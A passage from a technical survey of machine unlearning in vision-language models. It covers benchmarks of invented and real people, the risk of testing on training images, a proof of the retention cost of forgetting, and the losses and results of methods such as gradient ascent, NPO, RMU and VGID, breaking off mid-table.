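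Another score, the truth ratio, uses the model's probabilities instead of its written answer. Let $\hat{a}$ be a reworded correct answer and $a'_1, \dots, a'_n$ similar but false ones, and let $\bar{p}$ be the probability of an answer adjusted for its length:

$$R = \frac{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \bar{p}(a'_i)}{\bar{p}(\hat{a})}$$

If the reworded answer about Oslo has a probability of 0.4 and answers with other cities average 0.1, then $R = 0.25$. If unlearning changes these to 0.15 and 0.12, then $R = 0.8$, and the true answer is only slightly more likely than the false ones. $R$ can reveal a fact that the model no longer outputs but still assigns a higher probability than the alternatives.

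### Four more benchmarks

*CLEAR* (Dontsov, Korzh and colleagues, 2024) extends TOFU, a text-only benchmark with 20 questions about each of 200 invented authors. It adds a generated face of a suitable age, gender and ethnicity for each author. An image generator then produced pictures of that face in scenes based on the author's biography. The benchmark contains 3,770 captioned images and 4,000 text questions.

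Dontsov and colleagues checked whether the invented faces were realistic by comparing them with two collections of real faces using FID, a measure of how different two sets of images are. The distances were 74.4 and 69.2, only slightly more than the 62.1 between the two real collections.

Ma, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Vision Language Model Unlearning via Fictitious Facial Identity Dataset*, made FIUBench to test unlearning in response to privacy requests. They sorted generated faces into 400 groups by similarity and took one from each, so that no two people would look too alike. They gave each face an address, a phone number, a job, a health record and a criminal history. They assigned the health records and criminal histories at random, which makes these facts much harder to guess from a picture than the biographies in MLLMU-Bench. When they asked a LLaVA model that had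 not been trained on these profiles about 100 of the faces, its answers contained 3.4% of the private keywords.

*PEBench* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) places each of 200 invented people in the same 40 scenes, which gives 8,000 images. A model may have to forget a person's name but still describe the scene, or forget the scene but still name the person. The researchers call this test "scope". It addresses a problem from Jane Doe's request, where the model should forget her identity but still be able to describe the café behind her.

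MMUBench, from Li and colleagues, uses knowledge that LLaVA already has. It contains 20 real concepts, including public figures and cartoon characters, with at least 50 images of each. The benchmark measures forgetting and whether the unlearned model still writes normally. It scores fluency by how predictable the model's sentences are and diversity by how many different words it uses, so a model that repeats one stock reply gets a low diversity score.

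| Benchmark | Targets | Source of the knowledge | Splits | Main metrics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLEAR | 200 invented authors | Injected by fine-tuning | Forget 2, 10 or 20 people; retain the rest; 150 celebrity faces and general visual questions as controls | ROUGE-L, probability of the right answer, truth ratio, distance from a reference model |
| FIUBench | 400 invented people with private records | Injected by fine-tuning | Forget 20 people; retain 380 | ROUGE-L, truth ratio, GPT-4o mini as judge, general benchmarks, privacy attacks |
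| PEBench | 200 invented people and 40 scenes | Injected by fine-tuning | Forget 20 people or 5 scenes, with some of their images held out; retain the rest | Naming accuracy, ROUGE-L for scenes, GPT-4 as judge, a general benchmark |
| MMUBench | 20 real concepts | Original training | One training image per concept, with at least 49 for testing | Exact match, GPT-4 as judge, probability of the name, eight general benchmarks, fluency, diversity |

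OFFSIDE (2026) mixes the two approaches, by fine-tuning models on rumours about 80 real people in football.

### Benchmarks of what models already know

*PRMU* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, August 2026) presented a much larger benchmark of real people. The researchers sampled public figures from Pantheon, a ranking of famous people, across three levels of fame, 20 occupations and 74 nationalities. GPT-5.4 wrote questions from facts in Wikidata and Wikipedia, and the researchers kept only those that a larger open model, Qwen2.5-VL-32B, answered correctly without any fine-tuning. This left 1,080 people, 50,649 text questions and 41,303 image questions.

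The filter makes it likely, but not certain, that models can already answer the questions. LLaVA-1.5-7B is much smaller than the 32-billion-parameter model and may not be able to answer questions about a person even if the larger model can, so testers still need to measure each model's starting score.

PRMU also imitates a deletion request more closely than most benchmarks do. The unlearning method receives only the model, the person's name and one photograph, without a forget set or retain set. For methods that need examples, the model itself generates a biography, a list of facts, and questions with answers about the person. On Qwen3-VL-8B, gradient ascent on these texts removed slightly more knowledge about the targets than gradient ascent on Wikipedia articles, and did slightly less damage to knowledge about similar people.

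To find similar people, Chen and colleagues score every other person against the target:

$$s = N_1 + N_2 - \Delta N_3 - \Delta N_4 + N_5$$

Here $N_1$ is 1 if the two people have the same occupation, and $N_2$ is 1 if they have the same nationality. $\Delta N_3$ and $\Delta N_4$ are the differences in their birth year and fame, and $N_5$ is the CLIP similarity of their photographs. Each term ranges from 0 to 1. The five people with the highest scores become the target's neighbours. For a well-known architect, they would mostly be architects of the same nationality and a similar age.

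The next table shows Qwen3-VL-8B's scores on text questions before and after gradient ascent on 150 people. Multiple-choice scores are accuracy and the others are ROUGE-L recall, all from 0 to 100.

| Question type | Targets | Neighbours | Unrelated people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 94.6 → 94.3 | 94.2 → 93.9 | 93.9 → 93.5 |
| Fill in the blank | 71.2 → 68.8 | 69.8 → 68.4 | 72.4 → 70.2 |
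| Written answer | 77.7 → 59.3 | 75.2 → 58.5 | 76.3 → 60.0 |

The model still picked the right option 94% of the time, so much of the drop in its written answers probably comes from how it words them. A tester who used only written answers would wrongly conclude that it had forgotten quite a lot. The drop was also nearly as large for people it should have remembered. Chen and colleagues conclude from their full results that unlearning harms neighbours more than unrelated people, but in this case both groups lost about 16 points on written answers.

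Chew and colleagues tested a wider range of targets in their October 2026 paper. Their benchmark, GEMMU, covers 139 real concepts across people, landmarks, car brands and fruits. They collected the images from the internet and checked them by hand. Each concept has five images for training and ten for testing. The questions are multiple-choice, fill-in-the-blank or open, and each has an image version and a text version. The test questions reword the training questions.

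GEMMU also includes 40 invented people from CLEAR and 40 invented landmarks, such as the "Scarlet Whispers Abbey". Chew and colleagues could therefore compare injected knowledge with pre-trained knowledge of the same type, using the same models and methods. They tuned the training settings separately for each method, because shared settings can reverse the ranking of two methods.

### Scores on the training images overstate forgetting

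If a developer uses five photographs of Jane Doe for unlearning and then tests with the same five, a good score may mean only that the model learned to respond differently to those photographs. Machine learning researchers normally avoid this by testing on new examples. But Chew and colleagues found that CLEAR, FIUBench and several other unlearning benchmarks score forgetting on the data used for training. MLLMU-Bench, PEBench and MMUBench hold out examples of the forgotten targets, but not of the retained ones.

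Chew and colleagues compared accuracy on the training images with accuracy on separate test images. On the forget set, the model was less accurate on the training images than on new ones, so it had forgotten less than the training-image results suggested. On the retain set, it was more accurate on the training images, so it had also lost more of what it should have kept. A benchmark without held-out images can therefore make a method look better at both forgetting and retaining.

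Many of these benchmarks also test the model on general questions that it hasn't seen, but those questions measure only whether the model still works in general, not whether it recognises Jane Doe in a new photograph.

Testing on the training examples may be enough for some text, such as a credit card number, where the model has to stop producing one exact string. But a person's face looks different depending on the angle, light, age and clothing, so no forget set can include every version. Chew and colleagues found a larger gap between training and test scores for image questions than for text questions.

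GEMMU has only five training images per concept, so Chew and colleagues had none to spare for choosing the settings and used scores on the training images instead. They did not use the test images for this choice, so the reported scores are a fair test, but other settings might have worked better on new images.

### Injected knowledge disappears faster

Chew and colleagues next compared real faces with invented people, and real landmarks with invented ones. They used NPO, which makes the right answers less likely than in the original model, with the same settings for both kinds of knowledge. In both LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B, injected knowledge of the invented subjects dropped sharply within the first epoch (one pass through the training data), while pre-trained knowledge of the real ones decayed much more slowly.

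Averaged over eight methods, the difference was smaller but in the same direction. Chew and colleagues explain that some methods made the model forget almost nothing, while others damaged it so badly that it forgot everything.

They attribute the difference to injected facts being fairly isolated. A model learns about Lena Forsberg from a few descriptions over a short period, and unlearning can reverse much of that training. But it learns about a famous footballer alongside clubs, countries, matches and other players, so the same weights may support many facts that should stay.

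Chew and colleagues used LoRA both to inject the knowledge and to remove it, which may also have affected the results. LoRA allows only limited changes to the weights, so the unlearning may have been well suited to reversing the injection. They accept that full fine-tuning could give different results, but didn't test it because of the cost.

Kawakami, Egashira and colleagues (2025), in *PULSE*, found a much larger difference between invented and real people in the damage to the rest of the model. Using data from MLLMU-Bench, they taught LLaVA-1.5-13B about 100 invented people and made it forget 50. They also chose 45 celebrities that the model had learned well in pre-training and made it forget 20. All three methods lowered accuracy on the targets in both groups. But on MMBench, a broad test of image understanding, the model lost at most about 10% of its original score after forgetting invented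 people, and over 90% after forgetting celebrities.

The result fits the idea that pre-trained knowledge is harder to separate from the rest of what a model knows, but the experiments differ in other ways. Kawakami and colleagues mention LoRA for the experiments with invented people but not for the one with celebrities. If they changed all the weights in the celebrity experiment, that could explain some of the damage. A loss of over 90% also means the model had practically stopped working, so the experiment is weak evidence of what milder training would do.

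### A proof that forgetting has a cost

Chew and colleagues also argue mathematically, in their Proposition 1, that pre-trained knowledge should be harder to remove. Let $s_{\text{target}}(\theta)$ measure how well a model with parameters $\theta$ answers questions about the target, for example by the average log-probability of the right answers, and let $s_{\text{keep}}(\theta)$ measure the same for concepts that it should keep. Forgetting succeeds when $s_{\text{target}}$ falls to a threshold $\tau$ or below. The retention cost is the drop in $s_{\text{keep}}$, $s_{\text{keep}}(\theta_0) - s_{\text{keep}}(\theta_u)$, where $\theta_0$ and $\theta_u$ are the parameters before and after unlearning.

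For injected knowledge, $\theta_0$ is the model before the experimenters added anything. It was never trained on the target, so it already meets the threshold. Undoing the fine-tuning restores $\theta_0$ with no loss in retention.

For pre-trained knowledge, $\theta_0$ already knows the target. Its score has to fall by at least $\gamma = s_{\text{target}}(\theta_0) - \tau > 0$. Write the unlearned parameters as $\theta_u = \theta_0 + \delta$, so that $\lVert\delta\rVert$ is how far the parameters move. The proof makes three assumptions about models near $\theta_0$:

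- **Limited sensitivity.** Moving the parameters by a distance $d$ changes the target score by at most $Kd$.
- **Little room for improvement.** The original model is already close to its best on the concepts to keep, so the slope of $s_{\text{keep}}$ at $\theta_0$ is at most $\varepsilon_0$.
- **Quadratic penalty.** Any change $\delta$ leaves $s_{\text{keep}}$ at least $\frac{\mu}{2}\lVert\delta\rVert^2$ below what that slope alone would predict.

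The slope must also be small enough, with $\varepsilon_0 < \mu\gamma / 2K$. The proof then has three steps.

**Step 1: the parameters have to move.** The target score must fall by at least $\gamma$, and it can fall by at most $K$ for each unit of distance. So

$$\lVert\delta\rVert \ge \frac{\gamma}{K}.$$

**Step 2: moving them has a cost.** The change could improve the other concepts by at most $\varepsilon_0\lVert\delta\rVert$, but the quadratic penalty takes away at least $\frac{\mu}{2}\lVert\delta\rVert^2$. So

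$$s_{\text{keep}}(\theta_0) - s_{\text{keep}}(\theta_u) \;\ge\; \frac{\mu}{2}\lVert\delta\rVert^2 - \varepsilon_0\lVert\delta\rVert \;=\; \lVert\delta\rVert\left(\frac{\mu}{2}\lVert\delta\rVert - \varepsilon_0\right).$$

**Step 3: the cost is above zero.** Step 1 gives a minimum for $\lVert\delta\rVert$. Putting it into the bracket gives at least $\mu\gamma/2K - \varepsilon_0$, which is positive by the condition on the slope. Putting the same minimum into the factor outside the bracket gives

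$$s_{\text{keep}}(\theta_0) - s_{\text{keep}}(\theta_u) \;\ge\; \frac{\mu\gamma^2}{2K^2} - \frac{\varepsilon_0\gamma}{K} \;>\; 0.$$

For example, let $\gamma = 1$, $K = 2$, $\mu = 4$ and $\varepsilon_0 = 0.2$. The parameters must move by at least 0.5. The penalty is then at least 0.5 and the possible improvement is at most 0.1, so the model loses at least 0.4 on the concepts it should keep.

The quadratic penalty is the strong assumption, as Chew and colleagues acknowledge. It has to hold for every possible small change to the parameters, but a VLM has billions of parameters, and some combinations of changes probably have almost no effect on the concepts to keep. If one of those combinations also lowered the target score, the developer could remove the target with almost no harm to those concepts. The proof assumes this can't happen, so it mostly shows what follows if knowledge is entangled.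 Experiments are needed to find out whether it is entangled in a particular model.

The result for injected knowledge is also limited. Going back to $\theta_0$ removes every invented person, including those in the retain set. This counts as harmless only because the proof uses $\theta_0$ as the baseline, and $\theta_0$ was never trained on them. In MLLMU-Bench, the model has to forget 25 people and keep the other 475, and the proposition doesn't show that this can be done without harming the model.

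### Repeated deletion requests

A company that receives one deletion request will probably receive more. Unless it waits to process them together, it has to remove knowledge from a model that it has already changed several times. Kawakami and colleagues simulated this by removing the 50 invented people ten at a time, in five rounds.

Accuracy on the forgotten people fell with each round, but so did accuracy on the retained people and the MMBench score. After five rounds, the model had lost almost all of both. All three methods failed in this way, including the one that penalizes moving away from the original model. When the model forgot the same number of people in a single operation, it lost at most about 10% of its MMBench score.

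Kawakami and colleagues suggest that each round changes some parameters that the model needs for other tasks, and that this damage adds up. Testing after only one round can't reveal the problem, because the model still seems to work well at that point. A developer who expects many requests should therefore test the whole series, checking both earlier and new targets after each round.

One way around this is to collect requests and process them together, but people then have to wait. Removing more people at once may also cause more damage. Chen and colleagues used gradient ascent to remove 50, 100 or 150 people at once from Qwen3-VL-8B. The table gives ROUGE-L recall for written answers to text questions.

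| People removed at once | Targets | Neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 66.6 → 59.7 | 66.5 → 60.2 |
| 100 | 68.0 → 59.5 | 65.5 → 58.3 |
| 150 | 77.7 → 59.3 | 75.2 → 58.5 |

Neighbours lost about 6 points when the target group had 50 people and almost 17 when it had 150. Chen and colleagues attribute this mainly to group size, since each smaller group is part of the larger ones. But the scores after unlearning are almost the same in every row, so most of the difference comes from the starting scores. If everyone had the same number of questions, the last 50 targets would need an average starting score of about 97 to raise the mean from 68.0 to 77.7. That would be surprisingly high for written answers, so the table is weak evidence about the effect of group size.

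### What each kind of data is good for

Invented people are most useful when a tester needs to know how much forgetting is enough. Dontsov and colleagues trained a reference model on CLEAR's retain set only. On the forget set, its combined score for ROUGE-L, answer probability and truth ratio was 0.19, compared with 0.35 for the model trained on everyone. Successful unlearning should therefore lower the score by about 0.16. Four methods lowered it to zero, but all four also scored zero on the retain set. Xu and colleagues train a similar reference model for PEBench. Reference models also allow statistical comparisons, which can show more than a single score.

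Researchers can also control how often a model sees each fact about an invented person, and they can publish that person's health records and address without exposing anyone. They usually can't do either with real people.

Testing whether a method works on knowledge from the original training requires real people and concepts. Most deletion requests would be about this kind of knowledge, and the results from GEMMU and PULSE suggest that success with invented people doesn't carry over to it. A developer who has tested a method only on injected facts therefore doesn't know how it will perform on a real request.

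Even so, Ma and colleagues make a reasonable argument for using invented people. Someone who asks a company to delete their data is usually a private person whose details may appear only a few times in the training data, while a celebrity appears thousands of times. In that respect, an invented person whom a model has briefly learned about through fine-tuning may be more like that private person than a celebrity is.

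But Jane Doe also differs from an invented person, because the model learned about her during its original training rather than in a short extra session at the end. None of the benchmarks above covers people like her, who appeared only a few times in the original data. PRMU includes less famous people, but they all have public profiles, and its filter removes questions that Qwen2.5-VL-32B couldn't answer.

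For now, a developer would need both kinds of data. It could first run the removal method on invented people and compare the result with a reference model, to see whether the method reaches the right level of forgetting and to set the pass marks. It could then run the same method on real people the model knows, using new photographs and including the least famous people the model can still identify.

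## Training the model to forget: the loss functions and what they achieve

To change a model, a developer needs a loss, a number that is low when the model behaves as wanted. Training lowers it in small steps. At each step, the gradient $\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}$ gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and the weights move the other way:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}$$

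The learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of the step. Write $x$ for a question together with its picture, if it has one, and $a$ for the right answer. The ordinary training loss on a set of examples $D$ is

$$\mathcal{L}(D;\theta) = \text{average over } D \text{ of } -\log p_\theta(a \mid x).$$

For a single example, this loss is the negative of the answer score $S_\theta$, so it rises as the right answer becomes less likely. Most unlearning losses are variations on this one. Researchers designed many of them for text-only models and later applied them to VLMs by including the picture in $x$.

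### Gradient ascent

Gradient ascent (GA) reverses the sign of the ordinary loss on the forget set:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GA}} = -\mathcal{L}(D_f;\theta)$$

Lowering $\mathcal{L}_{\text{GA}}$ makes the right answers less likely. The intuition is that training raised their probability, so steps in the opposite direction should undo it. But the loss has no minimum, because the logarithm of a probability can fall without limit, and the formula doesn't show how low it would be in a model that never learned the fact.

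Gradient ascent also pushes harder as the model forgets. *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) shows this with a simple classifier, where the gradient on the right answer's score is proportional to $1 - p$, and $p$ is the probability of that answer. This factor is 0.1 when the probability is 0.9, and rises to 0.999 when the probability has dropped to 0.001. The largest updates therefore come from answers the model has already forgotten, and they change weights that also support grammar and other facts.

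Gradient ascent can cause what Zhang and colleagues call catastrophic collapse. They used it to make Llama-2-7B, a text-only model, forget two of the 200 invented authors in TOFU. The model came closest to a retrained one after six steps, then rapidly got worse at both forgetting and everything else. A developer could stop early, but the right moment varied from case to case without a clear pattern. Li and colleagues saw the same collapse when they used gradient ascent to make LLaVA-7B, a VLM, stop recognising Donald Trump. Most of its answers were blank or repeated one token, and its average score on general benchmarks was 9.0, compared with about 60 for most other methods.

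Some variants of gradient ascent limit the damage by applying it selectively. *Explainable LLM Unlearning Through Reasoning* (2026) describes weighted gradient ascent, which adjusts the strength of the ascent according to the model's confidence but gives little control over what the model forgets or what it says afterwards. Lin and colleagues describe a variant for VLMs that uses ascent only on the words tied to the image and ordinary training on the rest of the sentence.

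### Adding a term for what should stay

Gradient difference (GADiff) adds ordinary training on the retain set:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GADiff}} = -\mathcal{L}(D_f;\theta) + \mathcal{L}(D_r;\theta)$$

KL-regularised ascent (KL Min) instead keeps the model's predictions on the retain set close to what they were:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{KL}} = -\mathcal{L}(D_f;\theta) + \text{average over } D_r \text{ of } \mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\theta_0} \,\|\, p_\theta\big)$$

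The KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. For each possible next token $v$, it compares the original probability with the current one:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p_{\theta_0} \| p_\theta) = \sum_v p_{\theta_0}(v)\,\log\frac{p_{\theta_0}(v)}{p_\theta(v)}$$

The KL divergence is zero when the current model's predictions match the original's. If the original model gave "architect" a probability of 0.8 and "engineer" 0.2, and the current one gives each 0.5, the divergence is 0.19. Gradient difference trains the model to give the answers in the retain set, including any it couldn't give before, whereas KL Min preserves the original model's predictions, including its mistakes.

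Both methods still contain the unlimited ascent term. The retain term can't fall below zero, so past a certain point the easiest way to lower the total loss is to make the forgotten answers even less likely. *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) found that with gradient difference, the model first lost much of its general ability as it forgot more, then regained that ability as the forgetting faded. When the model was trained to forget 5% of the invented authors, its answers about the remaining ones deteriorated sharply, those about real authors less, and those about general facts hardly at all. With KL Min, one answer after two epochs broke down into "running running running".

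Li and colleagues point out that the ascent and KL terms can also conflict. The original model gives the target's name a high probability, so if the KL term covers text in which that name could appear, it pushes the name's probability up while ascent pushes it down. In their tests, a LLaVA model trained this way avoided Trump's name but still answered questions that depended on knowing who he was.

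### Negative preference optimisation

Zhang and colleagues designed negative preference optimisation (NPO) to keep the direction of gradient ascent but weaken the push as an answer becomes less likely. They started from direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. NPO uses only the rejected answer, which here is the right answer that the model should forget. Let $r$ be the answer's current probability divided by its original probability:

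$$r = \frac{p_\theta(a \mid x)}{p_{\theta_0}(a \mid x)}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}} = \text{average over } D_f \text{ of } \frac{2}{\beta}\log\big(1 + r^\beta\big)$$

The gradient for each example is the gradient-ascent one multiplied by a weight:

$$W = \frac{2r^\beta}{1 + r^\beta}$$

At the start, $r = 1$, so $W = 1$ and the update is plain gradient ascent. The setting $\beta$ then determines how quickly $W$ falls.

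| Current probability ÷ original probability | Weight, $\beta = 0.1$ | Weight, $\beta = 1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.89 | 0.18 |
| 0.001 | 0.67 | 0.002 |
| 0.000001 | 0.40 | 0.000002 |

Once an answer is a thousand times less likely than before unlearning, NPO with $\beta = 1$ barely pushes its probability down any further, so training is stable but may stop too soon. With $\beta = 0.1$, the push still has two thirds of its original strength, so the model can forget more but comes closer to collapse. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the push stays at full strength and NPO becomes gradient ascent. For a simple logistic model, Zhang and colleagues prove that the parameters move away from their starting point in proportion to the number of steps under gradient ascent, and that under NPO they keep moving, but only in proportion to the logarithm of that number.

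Answer length also matters because $r$ is computed over the whole answer. Suppose an answer has 20 tokens, each with a probability of 0.95, and unlearning lowers each to 0.665. Every token is still the most likely one, so the model gives the same answer as before. But $r = 0.7^{20} \approx 0.0008$, and with $\beta = 1$ the weight has dropped to 0.0016. A smaller $\beta$ avoids this. Papers use very different values. *Modality-Aware Neuron Pruning for Unlearning in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) sets $\beta = 0.9$, while Chew and colleagues tried 0.025, 0.1 and 0.4.

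In Zhang and colleagues' text-only tests, NPO did best when they added ordinary training on a retain set. When they trained the model to forget 20 of TOFU's 200 authors, only this combination kept most of the model's general ability while giving answers that a statistical test couldn't distinguish from a retrained model's. Raising the weight on the retain term, up to 2, improved both forgetting and retention. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the retain term preserves the usual form of an answer while NPO removes the specific fact, so the model responds as a retrained one would. At a weight of 5, forgetting got worse again.

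### Training towards "I don't know"

A developer can also give the model a new answer to learn. Maini and colleagues replaced each answer in the forget set with one of 100 versions of "I don't know" and trained on the result, together with the retain set:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IDK}} = \mathcal{L}(D_f^{\text{IDK}};\theta) + \mathcal{L}(D_r;\theta)$$

Both terms in the IDK loss are ordinary training losses with a minimum of zero, so there is no gradient ascent that could diverge. IDK also leads to an answer that is acceptable under Jane Doe's specification. Maini and colleagues chose IDK after finding the original DPO loss unstable.

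A model can learn when to say "I don't know" and still encode the fact. Li and colleagues found that "I don't know" training hardly shifted the probability of Trump's name in LLaVA, however many steps they ran, even though the model's answers changed. Chew and colleagues' results for Qwen3-VL-8B are consistent with this. After this kind of training, the model's accuracy on fill-in-the-blank image questions about the targets fell from 82.6% to 7.8%, but its accuracy on multiple-choice text questions stayed at 86%. Zhang and colleagues also found that models trained this way, or with DPO, tended to answer "I don't know" to common-sense questions.

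### SCRUB

SCRUB, which *Towards Unbounded Machine Unlearning* (2023) introduced, uses two copies of the model. The frozen original is the teacher, and the copy in training is the student. The student should agree with the teacher on retained examples and disagree on forgotten ones. *Machine Unlearning under Overparameterization* (2025) writes this as two losses that take turns:

$$\text{retain step: } \; \mathcal{L}(D_r;\theta) + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}_{D_r}\big(p_{\theta_0} \| p_\theta\big) \qquad\quad \text{forget step: } \; -\gamma\,\mathrm{KL}_{D_f}\big(p_{\theta_0} \| p_\theta\big)$$

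Here $\mathrm{KL}_{D}$ is the average divergence over the examples in $D$. The last few rounds contain only retain steps, which can repair some of the damage.

SCRUB's forget step is similar to gradient ascent, because the teacher doesn't change and the only way to increase the divergence is to make the teacher's likely answers less likely. If the teacher gives "Lyon" a probability of 95%, this is nearly the same as ascent on "Lyon". The divergence can also grow without limit, as the loss does in gradient ascent, so SCRUB depends heavily on its retain steps. In the original SCRUB experiments, leaving those steps out lowered performance on retained data too. Zhang and colleagues argue from their text experiments that a larger divergence on the forget set isn't always better, because a retrained model would still write fluent sentences of the same kind.

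### RMU

Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) changes the hidden states at one chosen layer instead of the answers. For forgotten examples, it pulls them towards a meaningless vector. For retained examples, it holds them where they were. With $h^\ell_\theta(x)$ for the hidden states at layer $\ell$, *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) gives the loss as

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RMU}} = \big\lVert h^\ell_\theta(x_f) - c\,u \big\rVert^2 + \lambda\,\big\lVert h^\ell_\theta(x_r) - h^\ell_{\theta_0}(x_r) \big\rVert^2.$$

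Here $u$ is a random unit vector, and $c$ sets the length of the target vector $c\,u$. Training moves the hidden states toward this target, so later layers receive a hidden state that carries little information about the person. RMU's forgetting term reaches its minimum when the hidden states equal $c\,u$, whereas gradient ascent can keep increasing its loss without limit.

The developer must draw the random vector $u$ once and use it at every step. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) tested a related method on Zephyr-7B, a text-only model. With a fixed random vector, the score on a test of hazardous knowledge fell from 54.4 to 26.5. With a new vector at every step, the model failed to forget, because successive steps pulled in different directions and cancelled out.

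RMU also needs a suitable layer and a suitable $c$. If the target vector is far longer or shorter than normal hidden states, training can change the model too much or too little. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) describes an adaptive version that sets the target's length in proportion to that of the original hidden state. Another weakness in VLMs is that RMU often blocks answers to image questions but leaves most answers to text questions intact.

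### The masked loss in Single Image Unlearning

Li and colleagues' method, Single Image Unlearning, avoids ascent by training towards a false identity. Besides the sentences about Donald Trump described earlier, which here name him "Jacob Campbell", the training data has examples about other subjects to protect unrelated knowledge. The loss combines ordinary training on these sentences with a KL term that keeps the rest of the model's behaviour:

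$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SIU}} = -\alpha \sum_t \log p_\theta(w_t) \;+\; \beta \sum_t m_t \sum_v m_v\; p_{\theta_0}(v)\,\log\frac{p_{\theta_0}(v)}{p_\theta(v)}$$

Here $w_t$ is the token at position $t$ of the training sentence, $v$ runs over the vocabulary, and both probabilities depend on the picture and the tokens before $t$. The masks $m_t$ and $m_v$ are 0 or 1, and they address the conflict between forgetting and KL:

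- **Positions.** $m_t = 0$ at the tokens of "Jacob Campbell". The original model finds this name very unlikely here, so a KL term at these positions would work against learning it.
- **Vocabulary.** $m_v = 0$ for the tokens of "Donald Trump" at every other position. The original model finds them likely, so a KL term that included them would bring the name back.

Li and colleagues used $\alpha = 0.9$, $\beta = 0.75$ and only six training steps for one concept. Success on new images dropped from 99.0% to 92.0% without the position mask and to 94.3% without the vocabulary mask, so the method worked fairly well with either mask alone. The table compares the full method with others. The two "20 concepts" columns give the results of removing every concept in their benchmark at once from the 7B model.

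| Method | Success on new images, LLaVA-7B (%) | Success on new images, LLaVA-13B (%) | General benchmarks, LLaVA-7B | 20 concepts: success (%) | 20 concepts: general ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I don't know" | 58.3 | 10.7 | 58.3 | 80.0 | 12.7 |
| Gradient ascent | 36.3 | 24.7 | 9.0 | 100 | 0 |
| Gradient ascent with KL | 33.0 | 17.3 | 60.0 | 100 | 0 |
| Single Image Unlearning | 99.0 | 90.0 | 60.7 | 97.0 | 24.9 |

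The two models with perfect scores answered every question by repeating the word "image". The comparison for a single concept may also be unfair to the other methods, because they may not have finished training at six steps. Li and colleagues report that most of them got close to their best success rate on the 7B model by step 10.

The method also has side effects. The unlearned model misidentified both Trump and his wife in a family photograph, but it recognised her when Li and colleagues cropped him out. They call this a positive effect, since the model seems to infer who she is partly from who is next to her. A developer whose specification requires other people to remain recognisable would have to count the misidentification as a failure. The model also invents facts to go with the false identity, which Jane Doe's specification rules out.

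### Learning from a model that can't see the picture

A 2026 method gets its training signal from the original model itself. Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *Visual-Noise Guided In-Context Distillation for Multimodal Large Language Model Unlearning*, call it VGID. It works as follows:

1. Take an image question about the target, such as "What is this person's job?"
2. Replace the photograph with random noise, and put an instruction not to reveal private information before the question.
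3. Give this altered input to the frozen original model and record its probabilities for the next token. It now favours words such as "sorry" over "architect".
4. Give the real photograph and the plain question to the copy in training, and train it to match those probabilities.
5. On retained examples, train the copy to match the original model on unaltered input.

With $x'_f$ for the altered question, the loss is

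$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{VGID}} = \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\theta_0}(\cdot \mid x'_f)\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot \mid x_f)\big) + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\theta_0}(\cdot \mid x_r)\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot \mid x_r)\big).$$

Both terms have a minimum of zero. Nobody has to write replacement answers, and the model learns a full set of probabilities instead of one fixed refusal.

Much of the forgetting comes from the noise. Before any unlearning, LLaVA-1.5-7B's answers about the forgotten people in MLLMU-Bench had a ROUGE-L score of 0.571. The instruction alone lowered this to 0.462, noise alone to 0.382, and both together to 0.109. The score also depended on how the picture was altered. After training, it was 0.200 when random noise replaced the whole picture, 0.420 when a white image replaced it, and 0.409 when heavy noise was added to the picture.

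| Model | Forgotten people, written answers (ROUGE-L) | Forgotten people, multiple choice (%) | Retained people, written answers (ROUGE-L) | Retained people, multiple choice (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 0.571 → 0.200 | 49.2 → 35.0 | 0.496 → 0.441 | 51.6 → 50.8 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 0.517 → 0.253 | 28.3 → 24.2 | 0.493 → 0.438 | 38.4 → 44.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 0.567 → 0.221 | 63.3 → 50.0 | 0.523 → 0.302 | 66.5 → 43.7 |

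On the LLaVA models, unlearning changed written answers about the targets a lot but had little effect on retained knowledge. Qwen2.5-VL-3B lost more multiple-choice accuracy on the people it should have remembered than on those it should have forgotten, and its fill-in-the-blank score on the first group fell from 16.2% to 1.0%. Much of the drop in ROUGE-L may come from refusals, since Qwen2.5-VL-3B still picked the right multiple-choice option half the time. On new images and questions, LLaVA-1.5-7B's fill-in-the-blank score rose from 10.9% to 13.0%. These percentages fit a test of 46 questions, so the rise is a difference of one answer.

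Training made the behaviour harder to undo with a prompt. Chen and colleagues added a prompt that told LLaVA-1.5-7B to ignore the privacy instruction. This raised the score from 0.462 to 0.518 for the original model given that instruction, but only from 0.200 to 0.220 for the model trained with VGID.

VGID's design suggests two limits. A model given only noise in place of the picture can't describe Jane Doe's coat, so questions about the coat must go into the retain set, or training will remove those answers too. A text-only question has no picture to replace, so only the instruction remains, and it is the weaker part of the signal. The experiments used invented people, so they don't show whether VGID can remove pre-trained knowledge.

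### Nine methods on the same test

Chew and colleagues compared nine methods on the real concepts in GEMMU. Seven of them appear above. The other two are LLMU, which combines gradient ascent with unrelated answers and a KL term, and MANU, which removes selected neurons instead of training.

The tables show results on held-out examples. The first two columns give accuracy on multiple-choice image questions. The next two give the average of six scores (multiple choice, fill-in-the-blank and written answers, each from the picture and from the name). Chew and colleagues rank the methods by the average on retained concepts minus the average on forgotten ones.

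**LLaVA-1.5-7B**

| Method | Forget, image questions | Keep, image questions | Forget, average | Keep, average | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 74.9 | 72.3 | 60.6 | 56.8 | |
| GADiff | 4.3 | 48.5 | 1.7 | 62.6 | 1 |
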